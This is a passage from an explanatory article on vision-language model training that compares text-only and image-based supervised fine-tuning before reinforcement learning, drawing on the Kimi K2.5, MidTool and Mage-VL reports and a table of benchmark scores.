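The ordinary score is still informative, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, but it is too unreliable for choosing between similar models. Held-out loss is useful only for comparing models trained on the same kind of data, since a lower loss on one dataset may just mean that dataset is easier to predict. Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding models with both a lower score and a higher held-out loss, then ranking the rest by Pass@64. A developer who needs to estimate the final score can run GRPO on a few of the models and fit a line to the results.

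They excluded Qwen3 from these calculations because its final scores were nearly the same whatever SFT it had received. They also did not test DPO or any task outside mathematics. Pass@64 is harder to apply to VLMs because many visual benchmarks are multiple choice, and random guessing among four options is almost certain to succeed at least once in 64 attempts. The measure would therefore be useful only for open-ended questions. It can rank models by their image descriptions only if something can reliably mark each description as right or wrong.

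### SFT on text alone

Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a more radical change called "zero-vision SFT". The model takes images, but its SFT data contained only text. Moonshot wanted the model to use tools on images, which pretrained VLMs rarely do unprompted, and considered existing visual examples too limited in variety. Most cover simple diagrams and operations such as cropping and rotating.

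The text examples instead taught the model to work through Python code. Code can also process images. For instance, a model can estimate an object's size by converting the picture to black and white and counting the pixels. After SFT, Moonshot trained the model with reinforcement learning on image tasks, including counting, locating objects, reading charts and solving scientific problems. Scores on four visual benchmarks kept rising as this training continued.

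In preliminary experiments reported in *Kimi K2.5*, SFT on text and images together gave "much worse performance" than text-only SFT on visual tasks that involve tools. The paper gives no figures for this comparison and suggests that a lack of good visual data may be the cause. The result is therefore compatible with the view that good image-instruction-response triples help and poor ones do harm. After text-only SFT, however, the model sometimes ignored the image until reinforcement learning corrected this.

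Before SFT, Moonshot had also trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data, including captions, object locations, text recognition, video and screenshots. A later mid-training stage added higher-quality multimodal data and long reasoning traces. The report's overview of these stages does not specify how much of the visual data consisted of instructions and responses, but the data covers many of the skills that LLaVA learned during SFT. Visual examples returned after SFT, when Moonshot collected successful responses from visual reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the model on them, which prepared it for later rounds. These examples had the advantage of being close to what the model would write itself.

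*MidTool* (2026) provides a clearer example in a small pilot study inspired by this approach. Its developers trained a model on part of FineVision, a large collection of visual questions and answers, before text-only SFT on tool use. The pilot left out examples of visual tool use, but the model still trained on image-instruction-response triples in the earlier stage.

*Mage-VL* provides the only controlled comparison among these projects. Its developers at Microsoft trained two models, both mid-trained on data from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. One then went through ordinary SFT on images, followed by reinforcement learning. The other went straight from mid-training to the same reinforcement learning, but its mid-training also included text-only instructions in mathematics and code, with about as many tokens as the image SFT. The table gives average scores in percent.

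| Benchmarks | Text-only SFT | Text-only SFT, then RL | Image SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General visual questions (9) | 61.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Reasoning (9) | 31.6 | 41.3 | 33.4 |
| Reading text and charts (4) | 55.4 | 59.4 | 49.9 |
| Diagrams and counting (2) | 52.0 | 56.9 | 50.5 |
| All 24 | 48.4 | 54.3 | 49.0 |

The model with text-only SFT averaged 54.28% after reinforcement learning, compared with 48.96% for the model with image SFT, and scored higher on 19 of the 24 benchmarks. It also reached its best result after 2,175 steps of reinforcement learning, while the model with image SFT took 4,415. Its advantage was largest in reasoning and in reading text and charts, and nearly disappeared on general visual questions. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the model with image SFT scored seven points higher.

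In this experiment, the text-only model skipped image SFT but was also trained on mathematics and code instructions that the other model did not receive. Most of the reasoning benchmarks involve mathematics, so the added text could explain much of the gain. A third model trained on both the images and the added text would show whether the image SFT did any harm. The developers suspect that image SFT makes the model forget how to reason in text, but they did not test this separately.

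One benchmark, which asks descriptive questions about scientific charts, also accounts for a fifth of the total difference. The text-only model scored 74.5% on it and the other model 47.2%. The text-only model had already scored 72.1% before reinforcement learning, so little of that lead came from learning better during that stage. Without this benchmark, the text-only model's average lead would be 4.4 points instead of 5.3.

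The mid-training data in this test probably contained fewer visual questions than the pilot in *MidTool*. *Mage-VL* describes the corpus from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 as captioned images, which teach a model to describe pictures but give it little practice in answering different requests. The text-only model still scored 81.1% on the English version of MMBench before reinforcement learning, so captions and text instructions together had evidently taught it to answer many questions about images. During reinforcement learning, the model practised on image-instruction data by answering visual questions with known answers, without copying responses.

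Microsoft did not use this recipe for the main Mage-VL model, which it trained on about 54 million image-instruction samples without reinforcement learning. That model scored 84.9% on ChartQA, which tests answering questions about charts, and 81.8% on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. The text-only model scored 72.8% and 61.2% after reinforcement learning. The main model had far more training of every kind, so the gap doesn't measure the value of image SFT. But it does mean the advantage of text-only SFT in the smaller experiment may not hold when a developer has tens of millions of visual examples.
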